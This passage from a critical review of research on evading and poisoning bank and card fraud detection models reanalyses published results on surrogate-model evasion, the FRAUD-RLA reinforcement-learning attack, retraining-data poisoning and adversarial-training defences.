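| Random forest | 96.2% | 63% | 93% |
| XGBoost | 93.6% | 80% | 69% |
| Active learning | 89.7% | 54% | 100% |
| Neural network | 86.7% | 85% | 44% |
| Logistic regression | 46.2% | 100% | 0% |
| BankSealer | 11.5% | 95% | 6% |

An attack here means all the transfers from one victim's account. The attack succeeded completely against logistic regression, but that model had already missed more than half of the frauds not designed to evade it. Those baseline frauds also differed from the ones in the attack, so subtracting the baseline miss rate from the attack's success rate wouldn't isolate the effect of designing transfers to evade detection. A better control would be to submit the same number of transfers of the same size without consulting a surrogate model.

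BankSealer did much worse than in 2015. Carminati and colleagues explain that they could tune the other detectors but kept the BankSealer settings chosen by the bank's analysts, which mainly treated transfers from abroad as suspicious. The attack used an Italian connection, so the 95% evasion rate reflects those settings more than BankSealer's design.

Carminati and colleagues report an evasion rate of 60% to 100% in their abstract, but their detailed results include lower rates. Active learning let through 54% of the transfers in the test above, and 45% when the attacker had the bank's own training data. The random forest's lowest rate was 52%. One table also swaps the labels of XGBoost and logistic regression, but the rest of the paper makes clear that logistic regression failed completely.

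### One victim, many transfers

It may seem odd that 63% of transfers passed the random forest while it detected 93% of attacks. The two rates answer different questions. If Xₙ is the number of transfers submitted from victim n's account, Yₙ is the number that pass and N is the number of victims, then:

evasion rate = (1/N) Σ Yₙ/Xₙ

attack detection rate = (number of victims for whom Yₙ < Xₙ) / N

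A single flagged transfer is enough to count the whole attack as detected. (The paper prints a different formula for the second rate, which would give the average number of flagged transfers per victim, but its written definition matches this one.)

Under the first plan, the attacker submitted an average of 11.7 transfers per victim. If each had an independent 63% chance of passing, all of them would pass with a probability of 0.63¹¹·⁷, or about 0.5%. The same calculation works for the other plans:

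| Plan | Transfers submitted per victim | Evasion rate | Undetected attacks, if independent | Undetected attacks in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7 | 63% | 0.5% | 7% |
| 2 | 5.0 | 60% | 8% | 16% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 62% | 19% | 32% |

The evasion rate hardly changes, but the chance of avoiding detection altogether rises from 7% to 32% as the number of transfers falls. This chance matters more to a fraudster than the evasion rate, because one alert can lead the bank to block the account and investigate the earlier transfers.

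More attacks went undetected than would be expected if the outcomes of individual transfers were independent. The outcomes are probably correlated, since transfers from the same account share a history and a recipient. If a customer often sends large amounts, every fraudulent transfer from that account is harder to detect. But the attacker also submitted different numbers of transfers for different victims, which could have a similar effect. If half of the victims had 4 transfers and the other half had 19, about 8% of attacks would go undetected even with independent outcomes. The published averages are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

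The amount stolen doesn't fit the evasion rate well either. Under the first plan, the attacker submitted about 936 transfers. If 63% of them had passed, the bank would have lost about 1.47 million euros. The reported loss is 650,507 euros, which is the value of 260 transfers, or 28% of those submitted. Part of the gap could come from averaging the evasion rate by victim, which gives an account with two transfers as much weight as one with twenty.

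Another possibility is that the researchers stopped counting a victim's losses after the first alert, although their formula includes every transfer that passes. If outcomes were independent, an account would lose about 4,250 euros before the first alert, compared with 18,400 if the bank never blocked it. The reported loss works out at about 8,100 euros per victim, which is between the two.

### Why more knowledge helped so little

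Carminati and colleagues repeated the tests with attackers who knew more about the bank. These are the results against the random forest, with the three plans in order:

| Attacker's knowledge | Surrogate's training data | Surrogate's features | Planned transfers submitted | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Older data | Different | 59%, 50%, 70% | 63%, 60%, 62% |
| Black-box with data | Bank's own data | Different | 60%, 56%, 60% | 57%, 57%, 59% |
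| Gray-box | Older data | Same as the bank's | 57%, 61%, 69% | 65%, 52%, 65% |
| White-box | Exact copy of the detector | Same as the bank's | 39%, 31%, 32% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

Attackers who had the bank's training data evaded detection slightly less often than those who didn't, and knowing the bank's features made no consistent difference. This is probably in part because the black-box attacker already had older data from the same bank and, in every test, the victim's recent history. An attacker with another bank's data might have done much worse, but these experiments couldn't show that.

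An attacker who knows only the data or only the features also builds a surrogate that differs from the bank's model, so the two models will disagree about some borderline transfers. A cautious attacker who sets a stricter threshold on the surrogate submits fewer transfers, and those are more likely to pass. Carminati and colleagues didn't hold the share of submitted transfers constant, so small differences in the evasion rate may reflect the attacker's caution as well as knowledge.

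The white-box result is true almost by definition, because the surrogate is an exact copy of the detector and any transfer it accepts will also pass the bank's check. The test is more useful for measuring how many planned transfers the attacker has to give up. The copy of the random forest accepted only about a third of them, while the copy of logistic regression accepted nearly all.

Full knowledge therefore made the attack safer but not always more profitable. Under the third plan, the white-box attacker stole 7.7 million euros from accounts protected by the random forest, and the black-box attacker stole 8.1 million. The black-box attacker submitted more than twice as many transfers but set off alerts on 68% of the accounts. Carminati and colleagues treat the white-box loss as an upper limit, but here the black-box loss was higher. They had tuned the white-box attack conservatively so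 that the detector never caught it.

### The limited number of alerts

Each detector in these tests flagged the 1% of transfers with the highest scores, because that is about as many as the bank's staff can check. The planned frauds also made up about 1% of transfers, so a fraud could go unflagged because other frauds scored higher. If a thief attacked only a few accounts, the detector might flag some of the frauds it missed in the test. The evasion rates may therefore be too high for a small attack.

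A larger review budget can make a big difference, as Carminati, Polino and colleagues (2018) found in *Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System*. Their attacker knew how BankSealer worked, had approximate profiles of its customers, and stole as much as possible while trying to stay within each customer's usual limits and in the lower half of the risk ranking. The researchers injected only 1% of the frauds their program generated and measured how many the analysts would find.

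| Share of transfers reviewed | Frauds found, customers with enough history | Frauds found, including customers with little history |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19% | 5% |
| 5% | 100% | 30% |
| 11% | 100% | 100% |

For customers with enough history, every disguised fraud ranked in the top 5%, although the attacker had aimed for the lower half. The attacker's copy of BankSealer must have predicted the real risk poorly. The bank's analysts could review between 1% and 5% of transfers, so the number of these frauds they caught depended heavily on how many transfers they reviewed. Reviewing more transfers takes more work, and at 5%, only about one alert in twenty was a real fraud. Even at that level, analysts would miss most of the disguised frauds once the test included customers with little history.

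In their 2020 work, Carminati and colleagues did not compare the detectors' false alarms under attack. They acknowledge that a detector which resists evasion may flag too many honest transfers for a bank to use it.

### Artificial frauds and a single bank

The bank's detectors and the attacker's surrogates both learned from artificial frauds designed by the same researchers, so they may have learned the same signs of fraud. This would make an attack transfer more easily than it would to a bank that had trained its model on years of real cases. But real fraudsters may behave in ways that the bank's experts did not anticipate and the models did not learn, and those frauds could be harder to catch.

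Carminati and colleagues also acknowledge that testing on one bank's data limits what they can conclude about other banks. They add that the experiments may underestimate real fraud detection systems, because a bank has more data and can retrain its models regularly. Lunghi and colleagues similarly criticize adversarial research for mostly studying static systems, even though banks process a continuous stream of payments. Retraining can also help an attacker if accepted frauds enter the training data. Paladini, Monti and colleagues examine this danger in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*.

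## Card fraud that learns from accepted and declined payments

The attacker in Carminati and colleagues' study knew about a month of the victim's past transfers, which usually requires putting malware on the victim's device. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, argue that this limits how many people an attacker can target, because stealing or cloning a card is much easier. Their attack uses reinforcement learning instead of the cardholder's history. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn a reward. Here the reward depends on whether the fraud system accepts or declines each payment.

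The researchers divide the features of a transaction into three groups:

x = ⟨x_c, x_k, x_u⟩

The fraudster controls x_c, which includes the amount. They know x_k, such as the stolen card's brand, but can't change it. They don't know the last group, x_u, which includes the customer's usual spending and the number of recent frauds at the shop's terminal. Even malware on the victim's phone wouldn't reveal the terminal's history.

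The fraudster may know in general how the bank computes its features, but has no access to the trained model's weights.

### Every query is an attempted fraud

A bank may block a card after any payment it declines, so a fraudster risks losing the card with every test payment. Lunghi and colleagues therefore give the attacker a fixed number of attempts and count every failure.

An altered payment also doesn't need to look natural to a person. Investigators see only the few payments that the system flags, so an odd payment works if the system accepts it.

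A fraudster can attempt only a limited number of payments, so they must choose between exploring, which means trying new kinds of payment, and exploiting, which means repeating what has worked. Suppose the fraudster has 100 cards, makes one payment with each, and knows a pattern that is accepted 30% of the time. Repeating it gives about 30 accepted payments. If the fraudster instead uses 40 cards to find a pattern that is accepted 90% of the time, and 4 of those test payments are accepted, the other 60 cards give about 54 more, for a total of 58. With only 45 cards, the same search would leave 5 for the better pattern and give 8 or 9 accepted payments in total, compared with 13 or 14 from repeating the known pattern.

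Most attacks designed for images handle this trade-off badly because they use many queries to perfect each example. Lunghi, Simitsis and Bontempi (2024) compared existing attacks under conditions specific to card fraud and found that simple random sampling did better than all of them.

### Learning one payment at a time

FRAUD-RLA treats each payment as a complete task with a single step. The program sees the known features, chooses the controllable ones and receives this reward:

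reward = 1 − f(x_c, x_k, x_u)

Here f is 0 if the system accepts the payment and 1 if it blocks it. The next payment has new known and unknown features, as if the fraudster were using another card. The program's objective is to collect as many rewards as possible in a limited number of attempts.

The program draws its choices from a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve in several dimensions. A small neural network sets the distribution's centre and spread, and the payments become more alike as the distribution narrows. After accepted payments, a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes similar choices more likely while limiting how much each update can change the network's behaviour.

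The network also learns how the features should vary together. A 900-euro payment may be normal in a luxury shop but suspicious in a bakery, so choosing the amount and the type of shop independently would waste attempts.

Unlike the bank-transfer attack, the program doesn't need a surrogate model or any training data.

### The comparison with mimicry

Lunghi and colleagues compared FRAUD-RLA with mimicry, an older idea from research on computer intrusions. A mimicry attack tries to pass as normal behaviour by copying its statistics. The attacker needs a sample of payments but no labels, because nearly all payments in a random sample are genuine.

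The researchers fitted four kinds of distribution to genuine payments, ranging from a uniform distribution to a mixture of ten bell curves, and drew the controllable features from these distributions. They reported the best of the four as the baseline. Fitting the distributions to the full training set instead of 1,000 payments made almost no difference.

FRAUD-RLA starts with no data, which favours mimicry in this comparison, but mimicry never learns from declined payments. A fairer test of the learning algorithm would also include a simpler method that uses the same feedback. Lunghi and colleagues suggest contextual bandits, which are algorithms for single-step problems like this one, but leave testing them to future work.

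The experiments used three sources of data:

- a generator that simulates customers paying at terminals and inserts frauds according to set patterns
- the public European card payments from 2013, often called the Kaggle dataset, which *Foe for Fraud* also used
- artificial points from the software library scikit-learn, in an easy, an intermediate and a hard version.

For each dataset, the researchers trained a random forest and a neural network. They added a fixed rule that rejects a payment if any feature is among the 10% most extreme values in the training data. The rule stops an attacker from succeeding just by choosing absurd values.

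The generator keeps the meaning of each feature, so its results are the most informative. The table shows the average success rate from the first attempt onwards.

| Model | Features the attacker can't control | First 300 attempts | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | None | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Neural network | Customer and terminal, both unknown | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |
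| Random forest | None | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| Random forest | Customer, unknown | 32% | 57% | 74% | 66% |
| Random forest | Customer and terminal, both unknown | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |

In the realistic cases, the attacker knows neither the customer's nor the terminal's history. In these cases, FRAUD-RLA failed about 120 times in 4,000 attempts against the neural network. About half of those failures came in the first 300 attempts, after which nearly every payment passed. Against the random forest, it failed about 2,880 times and did barely better than mimicry.

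Lunghi and colleagues say that FRAUD-RLA usually overtakes the mimicry baseline early. On the generator data, this is true only against the neural network. Against the random forest, FRAUD-RLA was still behind mimicry after 1,000 attempts in all nine combinations of known and unknown features. After 4,000 attempts, it was ahead in six of the nine, but in four of those by only two percentage points.

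Letting the attacker see the customer and terminal features without controlling them didn't help. The results after 4,000 attempts were still 97% and 28%. The researchers attribute this to the generator creating customers and terminals independently.

### Why the type of model matters

On the generator data, the random forest caught 82% of ordinary frauds and the neural network caught 81%, so a bank comparing them in the usual way would have had no reason to expect such different results under attack.

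The attacker knew neither the card's history nor the terminal's, so it had no information that distinguished one card from another. FRAUD-RLA still succeeded 97% of the time against the neural network, so it must have found a range of payments that the network accepted almost regardless of either history. Apparently the random forest had no such range, or FRAUD-RLA couldn't find it. After 4,000 attempts, the values it had learned did only slightly better against the forest than the best mimicry attack, which drew its values from a uniform distribution. The forest's decisions probably depended mostly on features the attacker couldn't control.

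A likely explanation is how the two models combine evidence. A neural network computes its score from weighted sums, so one feature can cancel a strong signal from another. If the terminal's history adds 3 to the score and the attacker finds an amount that subtracts 4, the total falls below 0 and the payment passes. A random forest only counts its trees' votes. If 60 of 100 trees vote "fraud" because of the terminal's history alone, changing the amount can affect only the other 40 votes, and the majority is still "fraud". Lunghi and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they cite earlier research in which random forests resisted attacks better than neural networks.

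The other datasets show a similar gap, though it is sometimes smaller. In these results, the attacker knew but did not control a quarter of the features, and did not know half of them.

| Dataset | Neural network, FRAUD-RLA | Neural network, mimicry | Random forest, FRAUD-RLA | Random forest, mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | 96% | 26% | 64% | 34% |
| Artificial, easy | 96% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
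| Artificial, intermediate | 88% | 8% | 7% | 4% |
| Artificial, hard | 87% | 33% | 61% | 37% |

On the easy artificial data, both models classified ordinary examples almost perfectly, but one let through 96% of the attacks and the other 3%. On the hard version of that data and on the Kaggle data, FRAUD-RLA got past the random forest more than 60% of the time, so using a random forest does not guarantee protection.

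Tree-based models can also fail badly when the attacker can make many queries. Zeng and colleagues attacked XGBoost on the Kaggle data and measured PR-AUC, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a model ranks frauds above honest payments. Under one black-box attack, XGBoost scored 0.77, compared with 0.65 for a neural network. But HopSkipJump, which needs many queries, lowered XGBoost's score to 0.002. A fraudster could hardly make that many attempts against a bank, so the forest's advantage over the neural network may depend on attempts being limited.

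The type of model might matter less than the features it uses. Lunghi and colleagues are studying whether a bank can train a classifier to rely mainly on features that attackers can't control or see. That would apply the lesson of the random forest to any kind of model, but it could reduce accuracy if a payment's amount and time are good signs of ordinary fraud.

### How realistic the simulated bank is

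Half of the examples in each dataset were frauds. Lunghi and colleagues say this doesn't directly affect FRAUD-RLA, but it does affect the system under attack. On the generator data, the random forest wrongly flagged about 4% of genuine payments. If only one payment in 1,000 were fraudulent, about 98% of its alerts would be false. A bank would need a higher decision threshold, so the simulated system may be stricter than a real one.

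The fixed rule is also strict. Even when it checks only one feature, it rejects 10% of the payments in the training data, and no bank could reject that many of its customers' payments. The rule presumably covered only the features that the attacker chose, although the paper says it covers any feature. FRAUD-RLA could hardly have reached 97% if extreme values in the customer's history had also made payments fail.

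In another respect, the target is too easy because it never changes. A real fraud system learns from confirmed frauds, and FRAUD-RLA's accepted payments would tend to grow more alike as its distribution narrowed. Once cardholders reported them, the bank would have hundreds of similar examples to learn from. The researchers expect fraudsters to act faster than most models adapt, so the attack might still earn money before then.

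The Kaggle results are hard to apply to real fraud. Because most of the dataset's features are mixtures of the original ones, Lunghi and colleagues assigned them at random to the controllable, known and unknown groups. A real fraudster couldn't freely set one mixture on its own, because changing the amount could alter many of them at once. The dataset also contains only 492 frauds. If the fixed features in each attempt came from those records, as the description of the algorithm suggests, 4,000 attempts would have used each one at least eight times on average.

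The simulated fraudster in FRAUD-RLA always receives an immediate and final answer and never has to reuse a card. In their 2023 survey, Lunghi and colleagues discussed a hypothetical attacker with unlimited cards, who could use each card only once and so avoid the problem of delayed feedback. FRAUD-RLA is close to that case, except that it limits the number of attempts. An attacker who had to reuse a few cards would also face changing card histories and delayed blocks.

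The reward also doesn't depend on the amount of the payment, so the program gets the same reward for an accepted payment of 5 euros as for one of 500. If the small payment passes 97% of the time and the large one 28%, the small one brings in 4.85 euros on average and the large one 140, but FRAUD-RLA would choose the small one. The survey mentions an earlier reinforcement-learning attack, published by Khalid El-Awady in 2021, that aimed to maximize revenue from a set of stolen cards, which is closer to what a thief wants.

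Lunghi and colleagues say that FRAUD-RLA is no immediate threat to any real system. It can't yet handle categorical features, limits on how often a card can be used, or delayed decisions by investigators. However, they used the same settings for every dataset, so a version tuned to one target might learn faster.

In his doctoral thesis, Lunghi (2025) presents the attack as one of a family of attacks that banks should know about, and as a tool for testing their systems. He concludes that ordinary adversarial attacks are ineffective against card fraud detection because fraudsters know too little, but that attacks designed for the task can work. Lunghi, Simitsis and Bontempi (2026) write in a book chapter that researchers have largely ignored this field.

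### What card criminals are known to do

FRAUD-RLA assumes that criminals don't study the cardholder first, and there is some evidence for this. Lunghi, Paldino and colleagues (2023) modelled sequences of frauds using real card data from the payments company Worldline. The FRAUD-RLA paper cites their work for the finding that most fraudsters don't seem to be influenced by how the cardholder behaved before the first fraud. The 2023 study also used earlier frauds on a card to predict the features of later ones, and added artificial frauds generated this way to a detector's training data. The results were competitive with other methods of adding artificial frauds, so the order of frauds on a card probably carries some information. However, the study doesn't show that fraudsters were learning about the detector.

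Better evidence of reactions to declined payments comes from the payments company Ant International. He, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from real sequences of fraudulent payments and the system's answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning begins with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. Inverse reinforcement learning begins with the behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it:

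r(s, a) = θ₁f₁(s, a) + θ₂f₂(s, a) + …

Here s is the history of payments and answers so far, and a is the next payment. Each f describes one aspect of the behaviour, and its weight θ is the strength of the apparent preference for it. For example, one f records whether someone switched cards but kept the same device after the system rejected a payment as risky. If this happens in 30% of steps in real sequences but only 10% of steps in the program's imitations, the weight of that f goes up, and the next imitations include this switch more often.

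The resulting artificial frauds improved Ant International's detector more than those from other generators did, according to He and colleagues. This fits the idea that real fraudsters react to whether their payments are accepted or declined, but other differences between the methods may explain the improvement. Fraudsters can also react without learning how the model detects fraud. Someone who tries another card after a rejection may only be assuming that the first one has been blocked.

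Card networks report that criminals use accepted and declined payments on a much larger scale in card testing, also called enumeration. Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (2025) describes it as automated testing of payment details through online purchases to guess a card's full number, security code or expiry date. Criminals make huge numbers of attempts and use the results to find out whether card details are valid. A decline caused by a wrong security code gives them no information about how a fraud model would judge a 500-euro purchase.

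Enumeration also changes the costs that FRAUD-RLA assumes. A guessed card number is much cheaper than a stolen card, so an attacker may be able to afford thousands of failed attempts. But most of those attempts would fail because the card details were invalid, which would do little to help a program learn what the fraud model accepts.

Some card testers do adapt to controls. Visa's *Five Forces Reshaping Payment Security in 2025* (2025), which covers the first half of that year, reports that criminals spread their tests across merchants around the world to stay within each merchant's rate limit. Evading a fixed limit this way doesn't require any knowledge of a trained model. A payment network with data from many merchants can still recognize the pattern.

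Visa also examined card data recovered from two underground shops, BidenCash and B1ack's Stash. Between 85% and 93% of the accounts were linked to enumeration attacks at least 12 months earlier, so the criminals had apparently held the cards before selling them. Anything they learned about a bank's fraud model from the testing would probably be out of date by then, though the card details could still be valid. FRAUD-RLA, by contrast, uses each acceptance or decline immediately to choose the next payment.

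In the second half of 2025, Visa blocked 13% more separate enumeration attacks, while losses from enumeration were 16% lower than a year before, according to Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026). Visa concludes that its defences are working and that criminals are moving to scams, in which they persuade customers to make the payments themselves. These payments can come from the customer's usual device, and the criminal doesn't need to imitate the customer. Visa, which sells fraud protection, gives only percentages for enumeration, so outsiders can't check how much of the fall in losses was due to its systems.

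Neither of Visa's reports on 2025 mentions criminals training a program on a fraud model's decisions. Criminals could be doing this unnoticed, since a bank would see only a series of payments and would find it hard to tell a learning program from a persistent thief. But Visa describes criminals adapting by getting around simple limits and switching to other kinds of fraud, and so far only researchers have publicly shown a program that learns which payments a fraud model will accept.

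## Fraud that corrupts the bank's retraining data

The simulated bank in the FRAUD-RLA tests never updated its model. Real banks retrain theirs, which helps once they know which payments were fraudulent. But an unnoticed fraud stays in the records as an ordinary payment, and the bank trains its next model on it. Biarese points out in *AdvBench*, a master's thesis from the Politecnico di Milano, that evading a regularly retrained system therefore also poisons its training data.

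Paladini and colleagues, from the same university, built an attack around this in 2023. They believe it was the first study of poisoning in fraud detection. The attacker controls the victims' online banking and goes through the same steps again and again:

1. The attacker studies a victim's past transfers and plans a fraudulent one that resembles them.
2. A surrogate model judges the planned transfer, as in Carminati and colleagues' attack. If the surrogate flags it, the attacker lowers the amount or gives up.
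3. The attacker submits the transfer. If the bank's system flags it, the bank puts the account on hold and the attack on that victim is over.
4. If the transfer passes, the system stores it as legitimate.
5. Once the bank has retrained its model, the attacker starts again with larger amounts and more transfers.

Larger frauds can come to look normal. Suppose a bank accepts a transfer if it is at most twice the average of the account's last five accepted transfers, and the customer has always sent 200 euros.

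| Fraudulent transfer | Limit at the time | Average of the last five afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 380 euros | 400 euros | 236 euros |
| 460 euros | 472 euros | 288 euros |
| 560 euros | 576 euros | 360 euros |
| 700 euros | 720 euros | 460 euros |
| 900 euros | 920 euros | 600 euros |

The bank would have blocked a transfer of 900 euros at the start, but it accepts one after four smaller frauds. The customer's own payments would slow the rise in the average, because every new transfer of 200 euros pulls it back towards its old level.

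In this example, only the account's history changes, not the rule. Retraining could loosen the rule too, because the new model would learn from several transfers of nearly twice the usual amount, all labelled as legitimate.

### Why the attacker needs no access to the labels

Many poisoning attacks assume that someone can edit the training data. *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025) reports one such test on insurance claims, in which the share of frauds that the model caught fell from 88% to 47%. According to the survey *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), mislabeling only 5% of the records caused this drop. An outsider would have to break into the insurer's systems to change the labels.

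The bank-transfer attacker doesn't need to do this, because the bank itself labels as legitimate every transfer it fails to flag. However, Paladini and colleagues assume that the bank protects a victim only after its system flags a transfer, which leaves out customers who notice the theft and report it. Over two months, some customers would surely check their statements. The bank could then relabel the earlier transfers as fraud, and retraining on the corrected labels would work against the attacker.

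### Why outlier filters miss these records

Removing unusual records before training, a common defence against poisoning, works badly here because the attacker chooses amounts and times that fit the customer's habits. Paladini and colleagues tested two such filters, one that compares each record with its nearest neighbours and one that uses an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce ordinary records. Neither filter reduced the thefts consistently.

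Chance also has a large effect on these results. With the autoencoder, average losses from a bank using a random forest rose by 46% when the attacker knew nothing about the system, but fell by 32% when the attacker knew part of it. Paladini and colleagues attribute such swings to the random choice of victims, even though they ran every test three times. Differences of this size elsewhere in their results may therefore also be due to chance.

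*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) reports similar findings for models that predict a number, such as a price. The attacker balances doing damage against staying inconspicuous. The attacks got past existing defences, some of which made the model worse than having no protection. The paper proposes a defence, BayesClean, that did better against this kind of attack, but the reported tests don't cover bank transfers.

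### Thirty victims over two months

Paladini and colleagues used two sets of transfers from one Italian bank, covering almost the same periods as Carminati and colleagues' data. The attacker trained the surrogate, an XGBoost model, on the 588,211 transfers from 2012 and 2013. The bank's detectors used the 475,767 transfers from 2014 and 2015. This second set contains roughly 4,850 frauds. Most are artificial, but 627 come from a collection of real fraud cases.

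The bank retrained its model either every week or every two weeks. In each simulation, the attacker chose thirty victims at random and stole from them for up to eight weeks, following a greedy, medium or conservative plan. The greedy plan raised the amounts fastest.

The researchers tested attackers with three levels of knowledge. The black-box attacker had only the older bank data and some of the victims' past transfers. The gray-box attacker also knew which features the bank used and when it retrained. The white-box attacker had an exact copy of the detector.

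The table shows the average total stolen from the thirty victims when the bank retrained every two weeks. Each range covers the three plans, and the first two columns combine the black-box and gray-box results. "Victims protected" means the bank flagged at least one transfer from the account. The support vector machine separates frauds from honest transfers with a single boundary.

| Detector | Stolen with limited knowledge | Victims protected | Stolen with full knowledge |
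|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 42,000–105,000 euros | 84–91% | 265,000–347,000 euros |
| Active learning | 47,000–63,000 euros | 83–90% | 213,000–328,000 euros |
| XGBoost | 117,000–265,000 euros | 62–77% | 363,000–468,000 euros |
| Neural network | 218,000–310,000 euros | 54–80% | 461,000–555,000 euros |
| Support vector machine | 187,000–350,000 euros | 57–67% | 836,000–1,029,000 euros |
| Logistic regression | 188,000–388,000 euros | 53–70% | 362,000–871,000 euros |

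Attackers with limited knowledge stole between 41,995 and 388,342 euros on average. Paladini and colleagues say that the bank detected these attacks between 55% and 91% of the time, although their detailed results go as low as 53%. A victim counts as protected in these rates even if several transfers went through before the first alert. Accounts without any alert kept losing money until the end of the simulation.

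With full knowledge, the attacker stole up to about a million euros without setting off an alert, which was expected because the attacker had an exact copy of the detector. Knowing only the features and the retraining schedule gave the attacker no consistent advantage.

Without an attack, these detectors wrongly flagged an unusually high share of honest transfers, between 4.4% and 9.4%. The analysts in the BankSealer study could review only 1% to 5% of all transfers. A bank with that capacity would have to raise its decision threshold, which would probably let more of the frauds through.

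A better surrogate can make the attack much more damaging. In an earlier master's thesis from the same group, *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Ventura combined several models into one surrogate and let the attacker control more details of each transfer. With full knowledge and a conservative plan, the attacker stole about 975,000 to more than 2.5 million euros from fifteen victims using transfers within Italy. Transfers abroad look more suspicious and brought in about 70,000 to 175,000 euros. In the gray-box setting, the bank detected between 0% and 50% of the attacks.

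Biarese adapted the fast gradient sign method and three other gradient-based attacks from image classification to bank transfers. Attackers using these methods stole far less than those using only the surrogate's decisions, except when they knew everything about the bank's system. Biarese suggests that the surrogate was less accurate in the gradient-based attacks. These attacks can't use XGBoost as the surrogate, for instance, because tree models have no useful gradient.

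### Can so few transfers change a model?

One objection to this attack, which Lunghi and colleagues raised in their 2023 survey, is that fraudsters can hardly add enough transactions to influence a bank's model. Paladini and colleagues' experiments did use very few. Their poisoning rates work out at between 55 and 203 accepted frauds per attack, among about 476,000 transfers. Even the largest attack therefore changed fewer than one record in 2,000, compared with one in 20 in the insurance test.

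Paladini and colleagues answer that the attack targets only its victims and doesn't have to make the model worse for anyone else. The largest attack got an average of seven frauds through per victim. If a customer had made the average eight transfers of their own, those frauds would be nearly half of their record.

This answer works for the account's history, but that history would change even if the bank never retrained. Each of the six detectors uses one model for all customers, with information about a particular customer coming from aggregated features. Measuring what retraining adds would require running the same attack against a fixed model, and the researchers report no such test.

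The other results don't settle the matter. The amount stolen by an attacker with limited knowledge grew by an average of 21% to 128% a week, but the attacker had planned to steal more in each round anyway. In most tests, retraining every week instead of every two weeks made little difference. The clearest exception was the neural network when the attacker had full knowledge, where weekly retraining raised the losses to between 729,000 and 914,000 euros. The model may have been learning from the frauds, but a weekly schedule presumably also gave the attacker twice as many rounds in which to raise the amounts.

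Paladini and colleagues' detectors do give recent data more weight, the exception that Lunghi and colleagues allowed for, but the effect is modest. The formula gives a transfer that is t hours old this weight in training:

weight = exp(−t / 4380)

A new transfer therefore counts about 2.3 times as much as one from five months earlier. This extra weight is not enough to make a few dozen frauds a large part of the training data. So Lunghi and colleagues may well be right that such an attack hardly changes the model, even though it changes how the bank judges the victims' accounts.

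### Training on artificial frauds

Paladini and colleagues also developed a defence based on adversarial training, the method that PBCAT uses to protect object detectors. The bank makes its own disguised frauds and trains on them before an attacker appears:

1. It trains the model as usual, on data that its staff have checked for fraud.
2. It picks genuine transfers at random and changes the details that a thief can't easily copy, such as the recipient and the internet connection. The amount and time stay the same.
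3. It recalculates the aggregated features and runs the model on the altered transfers.
4. It keeps the ones that the model wrongly accepts, labels them as fraud, puts them in place of the originals and trains the model again.

In one example, a customer's transfer of 3,100 euros to an Italian account becomes a transfer of the same amount to a Spanish account, made from a different connection. The bank repeats the procedure whenever it retrains.

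Because the method changes the raw transfer, a real payment could produce the resulting features. The method also needs no gradients, so it works for tree models. Paladini and colleagues compared it on the neural network with ordinary adversarial training, which uses the fast gradient sign method. With a black-box attacker, the average loss rose by 13% under ordinary adversarial training and fell by 57% under the new defence.

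The table shows how the new defence changed the average amount stolen, again with retraining every two weeks.

| Detector | Black-box | Gray-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | −99% | −100% | −76% |
| Random forest | −93% | −83% | −70% |
| Support vector machine | −91% | −86% | −73% |
| Logistic regression | −75% | −72% | −56% |
| Neural network | −57% | −65% | −35% |
| Active learning | −6% | −56% | −24% |

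The defence helped active learning least. When a black-box attacker followed the conservative plan, the loss rose by 31.89%, from about 47,000 to 61,000 euros. (The paper's introduction mistakenly gives this percentage as the smallest reduction.) The choice of victims alone could explain a difference of that size. Active learning was also one of the two safest detectors to begin with, so there was less loss to prevent.

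The defence works mainly by catching the first fraud. If that one gets through, the later ones are still hard to stop. When a gray-box attacker followed the greedy plan against the support vector machine, the defence cut the total loss by 68%, but the amount stolen grew by 256% a week instead of 83%. Paladini and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial frauds don't imitate the later stages of an attack well enough.

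The test may also overstate how well the defence works, because the defence's artificial frauds closely resemble the simulated attack. The attacker filled in details such as the connection at random, and the defence trained the model to recognize transfers with randomly changed details. Both imitate a thief who uses stolen login credentials on another device. Malware that sends money from the victim's own device would change fewer of these details, and Paladini and colleagues did not test the defence against it.

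There is some more recent support for adversarial training in fraud detection. Zeng and colleagues compared defences for a neural network in August 2026, using PR-AUC, where a higher score is better. These are the scores under attack on the three datasets where the attack had to keep records valid and could change only certain fields:

| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping extreme values |
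|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS, online payments | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| LCLD, loans | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Sparkov, simulated card payments | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.33 |

Clipping, which pulls unusually high or low values back to a fixed limit, never helped and sometimes did harm. On a fourth dataset, the European card payments from 2013, adversarial training didn't help either. All of these tests involved evading a model that wasn't retrained, so they don't show whether adversarial training would protect a bank that keeps retraining on frauds it has accepted.

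### The price in false alarms

Training a model to treat some very ordinary-looking transfers as fraud makes it more likely to flag honest ones. In Paladini and colleagues' tests, false positives rose by between 13.37% and 82.72%, depending on the model. The researchers had ruled out any version of the defence that more than doubled false positives. With these increases, a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of honest transfers would flag between 5.7% and 9.1%.

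This loss of accuracy continues whether or not anyone attacks the bank. Lunghi and colleagues warn that a bank that overestimates the threat will keep raising too many false alarms or missing more ordinary frauds.

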